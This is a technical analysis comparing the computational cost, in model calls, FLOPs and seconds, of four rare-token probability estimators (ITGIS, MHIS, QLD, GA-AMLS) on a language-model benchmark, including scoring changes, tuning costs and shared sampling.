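The figures come from Wu and Hilton's published budgets, except for plain Monte Carlo's single round, which assumes enough processors to hold every input. MHIS evaluates more inputs because it discards the first 1,024 steps of each walk as burn-in, during which the walk moves away from its starting point.

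Extra processors can run more walks at once, but the steps within each walk still run in sequence. Suppose MHIS used 320 walks instead of 32 and still kept 65,536 samples. Each walk would need 1,024 burn-in steps and about 205 more, so the number of rounds would fall from 3,072 to about 1,229. The total number of inputs would rise from 98,304 to about 393,000. Using ten times as many walks would therefore make the run 2.5 times shorter but take four times as much arithmetic. The run would need more than 1,024 rounds with any number of processors, because every walk has to complete its burn-in (own calculations).

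Parulekar and Liu's splitting method has even longer chains. At each level, it keeps the best 40% of its activations and then takes 900 steps, so it needs about 11,700 successive steps for a probability of 10⁻⁵ and 20,700 for 10⁻⁹ (own calculations). Each step handles 2,000 activations at once, which keeps a processor busy, but the steps must run in sequence.

The waiting matters less when there are many targets, because the chains for different targets do not depend on one another and a program can advance all of them in the same round. Each answer takes at least as long as before, but the processor is idle for less time.

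### Memory for the backward pass

During a forward pass, a program can discard each layer's intermediate numbers once the next layer has used them, unless a backward pass will follow, in which case it has to keep most of them. How To Scale Your Model estimates that training stores about 20 numbers per token for each unit of width in each layer. At that rate, a model with 64 layers and width 8,192 would need 84 terabytes to store them for a batch of 4 million tokens.

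By the same estimate, an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and width 4,096 must store about 5.2 megabytes per token to compute gradients. On a processor with 80 GB of memory, the weights leave 64 GB free, enough for about 12,000 tokens or 420 inputs of 29 tokens. A forward pass alone could handle roughly 32 times as many, since it holds only one layer's numbers at a time (own calculations). An estimator that needs only input gradients can store somewhat less per token, because some of the stored numbers are needed only for weight gradients.

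A limit of 12,000 tokens is far above the roughly 300 that an H100 needs to run efficiently, so in this example the backward pass restricts the number of parallel chains without slowing the arithmetic. It would slow the arithmetic if the weights nearly filled the memory. For example, 1 GB of free memory would hold only about 190 tokens (own calculation).

Gradient checkpointing saves memory by storing only some of the intermediate numbers and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. Recomputing nearly all of them adds about one forward pass, so a sample with an input gradient takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes instead of two. The number of FLOPs per gradient can therefore depend on how much memory the researcher had.

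### FLOPs, seconds and money

FLOPs are the most useful unit for comparing work done on different machines. Anyone who knows the model, the input lengths and the number of passes can calculate them without running anything. But they don't include the time that processors spend waiting for memory or for an earlier step. Ma and Patterson warn that a chip with a high FLOP rate may still generate text slowly. Two careful counts of the same forward pass can also differ by a factor of 4.9.

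Measured time includes time spent waiting, and it depends on the quality of the code. On an L4 GPU, Chen measured 62 milliseconds per generated token with 16-bit weights. Compressing the weights to four bits should make reading them about four times as fast, but one software package reduced the time only to 45 milliseconds, while another reduced it to 17. If two estimators run on different software, a difference this large in their times may come entirely from the software.

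Compression also creates a problem specific to rare events. Rounding the weights changes the model slightly, so a token that the original ranks first for one input in a million may rank first more or less often in the compressed version. An estimator run on the compressed model therefore estimates a different probability, and the researcher has to check or correct the result with the original model.

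Dollar costs can be compared across different kinds of processor, and they include idle time that the user pays for. In Chen's fastest configurations, an H100 generated a token in 11.8 milliseconds and an L4, with four-bit weights, in 17.4. For this workload, the H100 is cheaper per token only if its hourly price is less than about 1.5 times the L4's (own calculation). Prices also change for reasons unrelated to any algorithm, so a dollar cost needs a date as well as a machine. Ma and Patterson report that the high-bandwidth memory in these chips became 1.35 times as expensive per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025, and that all memory prices surged in 2026. A dollar cost also doesn't show how long the user waits, since renting one processor for 100 hours costs the same as renting 100 for one hour.

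None of the three units can be converted into the other two without further information. Readers can calculate the FLOPs and estimate the time and price on their own hardware if a paper reports the tokens per input, the numbers of forward and backward passes, the batch size and the number of successive rounds.

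## One language-model benchmark counted in calls, FLOPs and seconds

Researchers have published sample counts, FLOPs and running times for four estimators on the benchmark's two-layer model: ITGIS, MHIS, QLD (quadratic logit decomposition) and GA-AMLS (gradient activation adaptive multilevel splitting). ITGIS and MHIS search for inputs that produce the target token. QLD and GA-AMLS work on activations, here the 512 numbers from which the network computes its logits at the last position. Wu and Hilton introduced the first three in 2024, and Parulekar and Liu added GA-AMLS in July 2026. GA-AMLS makes among the fewest model calls of the four, but it uses the most FLOPs and takes the most seconds to run.

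### ITGIS: reweighting each position separately

The benchmark's input distribution p draws the token at each position i independently, with probabilities pᵢ. ITGIS replaces these with

qᵢ(xᵢ) ∝ pᵢ(xᵢ)·exp(sᵢ(xᵢ)/T),

where sᵢ(xᵢ) is a score for having token xᵢ at position i. The score is the gradient of the target's logit with respect to that token's one-hot entry, averaged over inputs drawn from q. Tokens that tend to raise the target's logit become more common. The temperature T controls how strongly the scores count.

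Suppose a position has 16 equally likely tokens, one of which scores 2 points higher than the others, and T is 1. That token's probability rises from 6% under p to 33% under q. If five positions each have one such token, all five appear together about once in a million inputs under p and once in 255 under q. Each of those inputs has a weight of about 0.00024 (own calculations).

The scores and q are defined in terms of each other, so ITGIS updates its average gradients, and therefore q, after each batch of inputs. It weights each input using the version of q that produced it, so changing q between batches doesn't bias the estimate.

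Because q still draws each position independently, ITGIS can't favour combinations of tokens. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a target whose logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same. If all tokens are equally likely, no single token raises the logit more than any other on average, so ITGIS has no token to favour.

### MHIS: a random walk through inputs

MHIS uses the target's logit for the whole input, M_t(x), as the score:

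q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(M_t(x)/T).

This distribution can favour pairs of matching tokens, but a program can't draw from it directly. MHIS therefore runs a random walk that visits inputs in proportion to q. Each step works as follows:

1. Choose a position at random.
2. Use the gradient at the current input to score every possible token for that position, and draw a replacement that favours high scores.
3. Run a forward and a backward pass on the changed input. The forward pass gives its logit, and the backward pass gives the probability of proposing the reverse change.
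4. Accept the change or keep the old input, with a probability that makes the walk settle into q.

The method for choosing replacements comes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding prompts that make a model ignore its safety training. A rejected change takes as much computation as an accepted one.

The constant that would make the probabilities in q add up to 1 is unknown, but it cancels in the ratio

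P(M(x) = t) = E_q[hit(x)·exp(−M_t(x)/T)] / E_q[exp(−M_t(x)/T)],

where hit(x) is 1 if the model outputs the target and 0 otherwise, and E_q is an average over inputs drawn from q. The denominator gives the most weight to inputs with a low target logit. The walk seldom visits these, so a temperature that is too low makes this ratio noisy.

### QLD: recombining stored activations

Wu and Hilton call QLD's approach non-constructive because it doesn't have to find any input that produces the target. QLD starts with n random inputs and stores each one's activation just before the output matrix. It then whitens the activations, transforming them so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated.

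QLD finds the shortest vector in the whitened space for which the model would output the target. If the activations were normally distributed, this would be the most likely of all vectors that produce the target, so it plays the same role as the engineers' dominating point. QLD then splits each stored activation into a part a along this vector's direction, d, and the remainder b.

It then treats a and b as independent and combines every a with every b. The estimate is the share of these n² synthetic activations for which the target has the highest logit. With n = 65,536, there are 2³² combinations, the same as the number of real samples used to compute the benchmark's reference values.

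The program can count the combinations without testing each one. For a fixed b, every logit changes at a constant rate along d. The target's logit exceeds that of each of the other 48,261 tokens only on one side of some point along that line, so it is the highest only within a single interval. The program finds this interval and uses a sorted list to count the values of a inside it.

The assumption of independence can be badly wrong even though a and b are uncorrelated. Suppose a is unusually large on one input in 1,000, and b is large on the same inputs, half the time in one direction and half the time in the opposite one. The two directions cancel, so the correlation is zero. If the target requires a large a together with a large b in the first direction, its probability is 1 in 2,000, but QLD would estimate 1 in 2 million (own calculation). On the benchmark, however, Parulekar and Liu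 found that QLD systematically overestimates, especially for the rarest targets.

### GA-AMLS: splitting in activation space

GA-AMLS applies the idea of subset simulation to activations. It also starts with 65,536 random inputs, but stores the activation one step earlier, before the network's final normalization. It whitens these activations and fits the product of 512 Student-t distributions described earlier to them. This product is the prior, the distribution from which rare activations are assumed to come.

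For each target, the method starts with 2,000 of the stored activations and ranks them by margin, the target's logit minus the highest other logit. At each level it keeps the 40% with the highest margins, copies them at random until it has 2,000 again, and moves the copies with the Langevin algorithm MALA, rejecting any move that takes the margin below the level's threshold. It stops when the threshold reaches zero and multiplies the surviving fractions to estimate the target's probability. For a probability of 10⁻⁷, 17 levels that each keep 40% give 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, and about 58% survive an 18th and last level (own calculation).

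GA-AMLS estimates the target's probability under the fitted prior, which may differ from its probability under the real inputs. The activations it finds may not correspond to any text. Parulekar and Liu varied the prior on 12 hexadecimal targets and counted how many estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. The share was 92% with a normal prior, 50% with a Student-t prior with 10 degrees of freedom, 8% with their default of 5, and zero with 3. Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails. Because 8% is a single target, the difference between the last two settings could easily be chance, but the difference between 92% and 8% is too large for that. Changing the prior has almost no effect on the amount of computation.

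### The budgets in calls

Wu and Hilton's budget of 2¹⁶ calls represents a different amount of work for each method. ITGIS and MHIS require a backward pass as well as a forward pass for every input, and MHIS also requires a burn-in. QLD and GA-AMLS require only forward passes.

The table counts an input gradient as one forward pass. The last column gives the number of times a method applies the output matrix to an activation without running the rest of the model. The figure for GA-AMLS is a range, from its value at a target probability of 10⁻⁵ to its value at 10⁻⁹ (own calculations from published settings and FLOPs).

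| Method | Inputs run through the model | Equivalent forward passes | Separate uses of the output matrix per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 65,536 | 131,072 | none |
| MHIS | 98,304 | 196,608 | none |
| QLD | 65,536 | 65,536 | about 65,536 |
| GA-AMLS | 65,536 | 65,536 | 23 to 41 million |

GA-AMLS therefore makes no more calls than QLD, and fewer than MHIS, even if every target needs its own set of stored activations. But it then evaluates hundreds of new activations for each stored one. A count of model calls leaves out these evaluations, just as engineers' counts leave out evaluations of a surrogate.

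### The published FLOPs and running times

Parulekar and Liu report the median time and the FLOPs per target for all four methods:

| Method | Seconds | Listed FLOPs | Work included in the FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| QLD | 1.33 | 3.34 × 10¹² | Work on stored activations |
| ITGIS | 72 | 2.30 × 10¹³ | Forward passes |
| MHIS | 132 | 6.91 × 10¹³ | Forward and backward passes |
| GA-AMLS | 408 | 2.67 × 10¹⁵ | Work on stored activations |

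They list three FLOP totals for GA-AMLS (2.98, 2.67 and 3.38 × 10¹⁵), probably for the one-, two- and four-layer models in that order. The ratios below use one of these totals, and using either of the others would raise them by at most 27%. The totals are similar because the three models have the same width and vocabulary, and almost all of GA-AMLS's computation is in the output matrix. The figures for QLD and GA-AMLS exclude the forward passes that produce the stored activations, because all targets share those passes.

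By these figures, GA-AMLS takes 3.1 times as long as MHIS and 5.7 times as long as ITGIS. It uses 39 times as many listed FLOPs as MHIS and 116 times as many as ITGIS (own calculations).

Applying the output matrix once to each of 65,536 activations takes 3.24 × 10¹² FLOPs, which accounts for 97% of the listed QLD total (own calculation). The GA-AMLS total is harder to explain. At about 50 million FLOPs per evaluation, it covers about 53 million evaluations, enough for 30 levels, but a correct estimate of 10⁻⁹ needs only 23 (own calculations). Some runs underestimate the probability and so need extra levels, but the program may also compute some margins twice.

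### Correcting the count for the importance samplers

The listed FLOP count for MHIS is three times that for ITGIS, mostly because the ITGIS count leaves out backward passes.

If the program computes only input gradients, adding the backward passes doubles the ITGIS total to 4.6 × 10¹³. If it also computes unused weight gradients, the total triples to 6.9 × 10¹³, the figure listed for MHIS. Tripling is a common convention, and *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025) also gives it for computations with backpropagation.

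The MHIS figure is 3.0 times the ITGIS figure, and two different counts would give that ratio. The first is 65,536 inputs at three forward passes each, which leaves out the burn-in. Burn-in also uses compute, so the true MHIS total would then be 1.04 × 10¹⁴. The second is 98,304 inputs at two forward passes each, which includes the burn-in, so the listed total would need no correction.

Whichever explanation is right, MHIS uses about 1.5 times as many FLOPs as the other sampler under any consistent count, because both run one forward and one backward pass per input and MHIS runs 1.5 times as many inputs. The measured times differ by a factor of 1.8, much closer to 1.5 than to 3 (own calculations).

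A second inconsistency affects the comparison with GA-AMLS. The ITGIS total seems to cover only the layers, while nearly all of the GA-AMLS total comes from the output matrix. If the software applied that matrix at every position, and the backward pass did equivalent work, ITGIS would use about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. The comparison between the two methods then comes out very differently in different units (own calculations):

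| Unit | GA-AMLS relative to ITGIS |
|---|---|
| Forward and backward passes, as forward passes | 0.5 |
| Forward passes only | 1 |
| Seconds | 5.7 |
| FLOPs, with gradients and the output matrix at every position | 11 |
| FLOPs, with gradients but layers only for ITGIS | 58 |
| FLOPs as listed | 116 |

On these models, GA-AMLS uses more FLOPs than ITGIS however one counts them, but that may not hold on larger ones. The FLOPs that ITGIS uses grow with the size of the whole model, while those of GA-AMLS grow only with its width and vocabulary. On a model with 8 billion parameters, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000, ITGIS would use about 6.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs per target and GA-AMLS about 5.6 × 10¹⁶, given the same settings and 29-token inputs (own calculations). GA-AMLS might need more steps to explore 4,096 dimensions than 512, and nobody yet knows whether its prior would fit such a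 model, since Parulekar and Liu tested it only on the three small ones.

### Why the methods run at different speeds

Dividing FLOPs by seconds gives each program's computing rate. The table shows these rates in trillions of FLOPs per second (own calculations). The first set uses the listed totals, the second adds input gradients and burn-in, and the third also counts applying the output matrix at every position.

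| Method | As listed | With gradients and burn-in | With the output matrix too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 0.32 | 0.64 | 3.3 |
| MHIS | 0.52 | 0.52 | 2.7 |
| QLD | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| GA-AMLS | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Taken at face value, the listed totals imply that GA-AMLS runs 20 times as fast as ITGIS. Batching explains part of the difference. Each GA-AMLS step multiplies 2,000 activations by one very large matrix, which a GPU does efficiently. MHIS processes only 32 short inputs at a time, so launch overhead takes up more of its running time.

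But batching can't explain everything, because ITGIS processes eight times as many inputs at once as MHIS and takes only 18% less time per input (1.1 milliseconds against 1.3). A typical ITGIS batch contains about 7,400 tokens, which should be enough to keep a processor busy. Arithmetic left out of the count, such as the output matrix, could explain much of the rest. Including that matrix shrinks the gap between ITGIS and GA-AMLS from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

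ITGIS must also convert its gradients into scores for every token at every position. If the program does this separately for each input, instead of averaging the gradients first, the ITGIS rate rises to about 4.5 trillion FLOPs per second (own calculation). The rates in the last column therefore depend on a guess about how the software works, and a low rate does not prove that hardware was wasted.

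The measured times also come from different sets of targets. Parulekar and Liu timed ITGIS and MHIS on the benchmark runs, but timed QLD and GA-AMLS on a smaller study in which they repeated each estimate five times. The choice of targets affects the median time for GA-AMLS, which takes longer for rarer targets, but makes little difference for a method that does the same work for every target.

### A change of scoring reorders the methods

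QLD scored worse than both importance samplers in 2024 but far better than both in 2026, although the samplers had the same temperatures and apparently the same number of samples as before. By then, Parulekar and Liu had changed the scoring and fixed a bug in QLD.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is

r − ln r − 1.

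The score is zero for a perfect estimate and infinite for an estimate of zero, which the samplers often return. Each method's estimates were therefore passed through a fitted curve, a·x^c + b, before scoring, with the constants a, b and c chosen to lower the score. The constant b turns every zero into a small positive number. The other two correct systematic errors, so a method that always overestimated by a factor of ten would not score worse for it. Fitting the constants requires known probabilities, which someone using an estimator on a new problem wouldn't have.

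On this scoring, QLD in turn beat a baseline that fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. That baseline was barely better than guessing the same number for every target. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. The Alignment Research Center suspects that larger models are less linear and depend more on interactions between tokens, which only MHIS can account for.

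Parulekar and Liu dropped the fitted curve and designed a new loss, the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss. Its parameter α sets how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. At α = 1.5 it penalizes both about equally. At α = 2 it is the Itakura–Saito loss, apart from a small constant ε that keeps it finite when the estimate is zero. The table shows the losses for individual errors, ignoring ε (own calculations).

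| Estimate | SPB loss, α = 1.5 | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

Averaged over the eight input distributions, the four methods had these losses:

| Model | Loss | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | α = 1.5 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
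| 2 layers | α = 1.5 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers | α = 1.5 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 layer | α = 2 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | α = 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | α = 2 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS has the lowest loss on two models and roughly ties with QLD on the third. At α = 2, QLD has the lowest loss on all three, because that loss penalizes overestimates only lightly. Each method's estimates and computation are the same at both values of α.

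QLD overtook the importance samplers probably more because the fitted curve was dropped than because the bug was fixed. Dropping the curve exposed the samplers' estimates of zero. At α = 2, a single estimate of zero for a target at 10⁻⁵ scores about 30 million, which alone adds about 118,000 to the average over 256 targets (own calculation). The bug fix also improved QLD's results, because the bug had made QLD reject some valid vectors when it searched for the shortest one that produces the target. The shape of the loss doesn't explain the change in ranking, since QLD beats both samplers by a factor of at least 140 even at α = 2, where the loss is nearly the one from 2024.

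That makes the size of the samplers' losses somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on the choice of ε. Parulekar and Liu found that raising ε lowers these losses steeply. At the largest values they tried, the samplers' ranking against the other methods also changed. GA-AMLS at α = 1.5 kept its lead on the one- and four-layer models at every value of ε.

After all the changes, ITGIS still does better than MHIS on the one-layer model, and MHIS still does better on the four-layer one. Neither method changed, and both return zeros, so the new scoring applies to both in the same way.

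### Where the extra computation pays

GA-AMLS and QLD tie on the two-layer model because of one input distribution, hexadecimal strings, on which GA-AMLS had a loss of 273 and QLD had 66. Averaged over the other seven distributions, GA-AMLS had a loss of 19 and QLD had 52 (own calculations).

Which method does better also depends on how rare the target is. Parulekar and Liu grouped the targets by how often they appeared among the 2³² reference samples. For the rarest group, with 5 to 19 appearances, GA-AMLS had a loss five to eight times lower than QLD on every model. The reference values for that group are rough, but GA-AMLS also had the lower loss for targets with 50 to 199 appearances, whose reference values have errors of at most 14%. For targets with at least 2,000 appearances, or probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, QLD was clearly better on the two- and four-layer models and nearly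 equal on the one-layer model. GA-AMLS takes 300 times as long as QLD, and for these more common targets the extra time brings little or no benefit.

Plain Monte Carlo is also competitive for the more common targets at the same number of FLOPs. The 2.67 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs that GA-AMLS uses for one target are enough for about 6.4 million forward passes, if the output matrix is applied only at the last position. That many random inputs give a relative error of 12% at a target probability of 10⁻⁵ and 39% at 10⁻⁶. At 10⁻⁷ they would return zero about half the time (own calculations). The errors of GA-AMLS vary between targets with a standard deviation of at least 0.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, which is a factor of five. Plain sampling should therefore be much more accurate than GA-AMLS for the most probable targets in the benchmark, but less accurate for the least probable ones, where it finds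 no occurrences.

Plain sampling does worse when cost is counted in seconds, but the conclusion doesn't change. At the speed measured for ITGIS, which includes a backward pass for each input, plain sampling could process about 370,000 inputs in 408 seconds. Its relative error for a probability of 10⁻⁵ would then be 52% (own calculation), still much smaller than a factor of five. A program that skipped the backward passes would process more inputs in the same time and have a smaller error.

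### More samples do not help QLD

Wu and Hilton found that QLD stops improving as it gets more samples, and that it levels off at a worse score than importance sampling. So under their scoring, using less compute per sample can't make QLD more accurate than ITGIS at its full budget. QLD takes 1.33 seconds per target and ITGIS takes 72, so QLD could run 54 times in the same time, but averaging the 54 answers wouldn't remove their shared bias.

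Parulekar and Liu ran QLD and GA-AMLS five times on each of 264 targets, and the repeated runs show that little of the error is random. Repeating QLD on the same target typically changed its estimate by about 10% or less (0.04 in the logarithm). The errors varied far more between targets, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.8 in the logarithm, or a factor of 4 to 63. Limited resolution doesn't explain the errors either, because with 2³² combinations QLD can return positive estimates as small as 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is below the probability of the rarest target in the benchmark (own calculation).

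QLD's speed could still matter if time were very short. In 1.33 seconds, ITGIS could process only about 1,200 inputs, or fewer than five batches (own calculation), so it would have little chance to learn a good q. QLD might well score better than ITGIS in that time, even under the 2024 scoring, provided that its stored activations already exist. Sampling also fails on some problems whatever the budget. The Alignment Research Center's example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, so an importance sampler would return zero, but anyone who treats the hash as random can estimate the probability immediately.

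GA-AMLS has the same imbalance between bias and random error, which suggests that it does far more computation than it needs. Differences between repeated runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in its errors, and typically 0.2%. Using 200 activations instead of 2,000 would cut the FLOPs tenfold and, if random variance is inversely proportional to the number of activations, would raise the 1.2% to only about 12% of the present variance. The number of steps also looks higher than necessary, since successive margins stay correlated for only about 9 to 13 steps. Cutting the 900 steps per level to 225 would divide both the time and the remaining FLOPs by four.

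With both cuts, GA-AMLS would use about 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOPs per target, slightly less than the listed total for MHIS, and would take at most about 100 seconds (own calculations). This extrapolation from published diagnostics could fail if other features of the activations settle more slowly than their margins. The cuts would also not reduce the largest source of error, the mismatch between the prior and the real activations.

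## Costs shared between targets, tuning and reference values

The benchmark's published totals leave out two terms in the full cost formula: the shared forward passes that QLD and GA-AMLS use, and all tuning. How much these omissions matter depends mainly on how many targets the user has.

### One set of activations for many targets

For each model and input distribution, Wu and Hilton ran 65,536 random inputs through the model once and used the stored activations for QLD on every target. ITGIS and MHIS required new inputs for each target because their sampling distributions depend on the target.

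On the two-layer model, producing the shared set takes as many forward passes as one ITGIS run, or 2.30 × 10¹³ FLOPs. QLD then needs 3.34 × 10¹² FLOPs per target. The table divides the FLOPs for the shared set equally among the targets (own calculations).

| Targets sharing the set | QLD, FLOPs per target | ITGIS, forward passes only | ITGIS, with input gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 × 10¹³ | 2.3 × 10¹³ | 4.6 × 10¹³ |
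| 2 | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 2.3 × 10¹³ | 4.6 × 10¹³ |
| 7 | 6.6 × 10¹² | 2.3 × 10¹³ | 4.6 × 10¹³ |
| 256 | 3.4 × 10¹² | 2.3 × 10¹³ | 4.6 × 10¹³ |

For a single target, QLD appears to use 14% more FLOPs than ITGIS if backward passes aren't counted. The difference probably arises only because the QLD total includes the output matrix, which the ITGIS total seems to omit. Adding the matrix to the ITGIS total brings the two totals within 1% of each other (own calculation). If backward passes are counted, QLD uses fewer FLOPs than ITGIS even for a single target.

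With 256 targets, QLD uses about a seventh of the FLOPs of ITGIS counting only forward passes, or a thirteenth counting input gradients too. The gap in running time is wider. Producing the shared set should take no longer than the 72 seconds of an ITGIS run, since that run also includes backward passes. QLD therefore needs at most about 1.6 seconds per target, which makes it at least about 45 times as fast (own calculations).

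Sharing the set among more than about seven targets saves little further computation, because the work on each target then exceeds its share of the work of producing the set. But targets could share most of the per-target work too. A program could compute all the logits of the stored activations once, keep them in about 13 GB of memory, and adjust them for each new target. With 256 targets, this would reduce QLD's computation to roughly 2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per target (own calculations).

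For GA-AMLS, charging the whole shared set to one target would add less than 1% to the total (own calculation).

An unrepresentative shared set of activations affects every estimate made from it. Parulekar and Liu generated one set for each model and distribution. If their five repeated runs per target all used that set, the small differences between the runs don't include the random error from drawing it. Repeating QLD with newly drawn activations would measure that error.

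### Plain sampling can be shared too

Within the benchmark's budget, plain sampling finds almost no occurrences of most individual targets. But every random input produces some token, so a program can count the occurrences of all 48,262 tokens in the same sample.

Running an importance sampler on 256 targets takes at least 256 × 65,536 = 2²⁴ forward passes, or about 16.8 million. The fair comparison is one plain sample of that size, shared by all the targets. The table gives the expected number of hits per target when plain sampling uses the same total number of forward passes as each method. For the GA-AMLS column, that total is the method's FLOPs on the two-layer model converted into forward passes, with the output matrix applied only at the last position (own calculations).

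| Target probability | Importance sampling, forward passes only: 16.8 million | ITGIS with input gradients: 33.6 million | MHIS with gradients and burn-in: 50.3 million | GA-AMLS: 1.65 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 168 | 336 | 503 | 16,500 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 17 | 34 | 50 | 1,650 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 165 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 17 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1.7 |

With 16.8 million inputs, plain sampling has a relative error of about 8% for a probability of 10⁻⁵ and 24% for 10⁻⁶. Its chance of at least one hit is 81% at 10⁻⁷ but less than 2% at 10⁻⁹. Counting gradients doubles or triples the expected number of hits, which is still too few for the rarest targets (own calculations).

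Parulekar and Liu's breakdown of targets by reference count allows an estimate of how much of the benchmark a shared sample would cover. A sample of 2²⁴ is 1/256 of the reference run, so a target that appeared 2,000 times in the reference run should appear about eight times in the sample. About 26% of the 5,926 targets appeared at least 2,000 times in the reference run. Plain sampling would estimate these targets with a relative error of at most 36%, and its average loss on them would be below 1 under the roughly symmetric setting of the SPB loss. QLD's losses on the same targets were 10 to 15, and GA-AMLS's were 13 to 89. Across the benchmark, a shared sample would hit between 43% and 62% of targets at least once (own calculations, which ignore the smaller budget for hexadecimal distributions with fewer targets).

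The Alignment Research Center treats the score for guessing the best constant as naive sampling's score, because the fitted curve maps every zero estimate to the same number. This is nearly right for separate samples of 65,536. With the combined budget, however, about half of naive sampling's estimates would be above zero, so this treatment understates what it could achieve.

GA-AMLS looks much worse when a single plain-sampling run is shared between all its 256 estimates. Those estimates use as many FLOPs as 1.65 billion plain forward passes, 38% of the reference run. With that many passes, plain sampling would have a relative error of 25% at a probability of 10⁻⁸, while GA-AMLS is typically wrong by a factor of five or more. The choice is less clear only near 10⁻⁹, where plain sampling would return zero 19% of the time. GA-AMLS does better if the comparison uses seconds. Its 256 estimates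 take about 29 hours. In that time, plain sampling at the speed of ITGIS could process about 95 million inputs, enough for about ten hits at 10⁻⁷ but only one at 10⁻⁸ (own calculations). A program written for plain sampling should be faster.

QLD compares better with plain sampling because it uses little computation. Its 256 estimates, including the shared set, together use as many FLOPs as about 2.1 million plain forward passes. That many inputs would yield on average 21 hits at a probability of 10⁻⁵, two at 10⁻⁶ and 0.2 at 10⁻⁷ (own calculations). Plain sampling is therefore the better choice only near the top of the benchmark's probability range.

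Importance samplers could also share samples between targets, because an input drawn while searching for one target sometimes produces another. The program can count that hit without bias if it weights the input by its original probability divided by its average probability under all 256 sampling distributions. Eric Veach and Leonidas Guibas introduced this weighting, called the balance heuristic, for computer graphics in 1995. It suits ITGIS, whose distributions are simple products over positions, but is harder to use with MHIS, whose distributions have unknown normalizing constants.

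### One budget divided among 256 targets

Suppose instead that the whole set of 256 targets gets a budget of 65,536 model calls. QLD can proceed as before, since its shared set uses the entire budget. ITGIS has 256 inputs for each target, which is one batch. Its scores start at zero, so it draws that batch from the original distribution and uses its entire budget on plain sampling. If backward passes also count, it can't complete even one batch.

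MHIS has enough for eight steps in each of its walks, far short of its burn-in. Neither sampler can work under this budget.

A budget in calls favours QLD here, because it doesn't count the work on the output matrix. For 256 targets, QLD's work on the stored activations takes 37 times as many FLOPs as producing them. If each method gets as many FLOPs as QLD uses, ITGIS can process about 4,900 inputs per target, or 19 batches, including input gradients. That gives it some chance to learn a useful distribution. MHIS could take about 150 steps per walk and would still be in its burn-in period (own calculations).

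The original comparison gave 65,536 calls to each target, even though QLD's calls were the same for every target. Whether the budget should apply to each target or to all of them together depends on the user. Someone with one target can use the full budget on it, while someone with 256 targets and a fixed amount of computing time has to divide it.

### What tuning adds

Wu and Hilton chose a temperature separately for each importance sampler, model and distribution. They tried nine temperatures on 100 tokens, which took 900 runs, while the final evaluation took at most 256. They do not state how many samples each tuning run used. If each used the full 65,536, tuning took 3.5 times as much computation as the evaluation, and including it multiplies the computation per target by 4.5. If the tuning runs were a tenth as long, including them adds 35% (own calculations).

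Full-length tuning runs would also strengthen the case for plain sampling shared between targets. With such runs, ITGIS would have used about 152 million forward and backward passes on one distribution. Plain sampling with that many inputs would produce an average of 15 hits for a target with probability 10⁻⁷ and 1.5 for one with probability 10⁻⁸ (own calculations).

The tuning tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which are large enough for plain sampling to provide the reference values. Ten million inputs give an error of at most 10% for all 100 tokens at once. A user could therefore tune in the same way without knowing the probabilities of the rare targets. However, the best temperature for a common token may not be the best for one a thousand times rarer.

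Parulekar and Liu reused the 2024 temperatures, so ITGIS and MHIS needed no further tuning in their comparison. During development, they tuned GA-AMLS on four of the eight distributions, using 100 tokens in the same probability range. The best prior and move type were the same for every distribution and model size, so they could divide the tuning compute across the entire benchmark. Testing one setting on 100 tokens from one distribution takes roughly a tenth of the FLOPs of the 256 final estimates, assuming 2,000 activations and 750 steps per level (own calculation). Testing about ten settings would therefore double the total for that distribution.

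QLD has no temperature to tune, but the Alignment Research Center reports choosing the method's direction after experimenting with several candidates. A user who adopts the published direction doesn't have to repeat that work, just as an engineer can adopt a published learning function. Temperature tuning does have to be repeated if each new model or distribution needs its own temperature.

### Calibration needs the answers

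Wu and Hilton fitted a curve to each method's estimates before scoring them, which also required known probabilities. They used leave-one-out cross-validation, so the curve for each target was fitted using only the known probabilities of the other targets.

The reference run for one distribution, divided among 256 targets, takes 2²⁴ forward passes per target, or 256 times the stated budget (own calculation). A user who had to perform this calibration would already have estimates of all the targets from the reference run.

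Calibrating on common tokens would take less compute, but it might not handle estimates of zero. Common tokens seldom produce such estimates, and a replacement value suited to common tokens would be far too high for a target with probability 10⁻⁹. Parulekar and Liu dropped the curve and use reference values only to score the estimates, so the reference values add no compute to using an estimator.

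### The reference run

For the two-layer model, 2³² forward passes take about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per distribution. This would take half an hour at an H100's peak rate, or about three days at the rate GA-AMLS achieved (own calculations). The computation is for testing estimators, and researchers can avoid repeating it by reusing reference values, as Parulekar and Liu did with the 2024 values.

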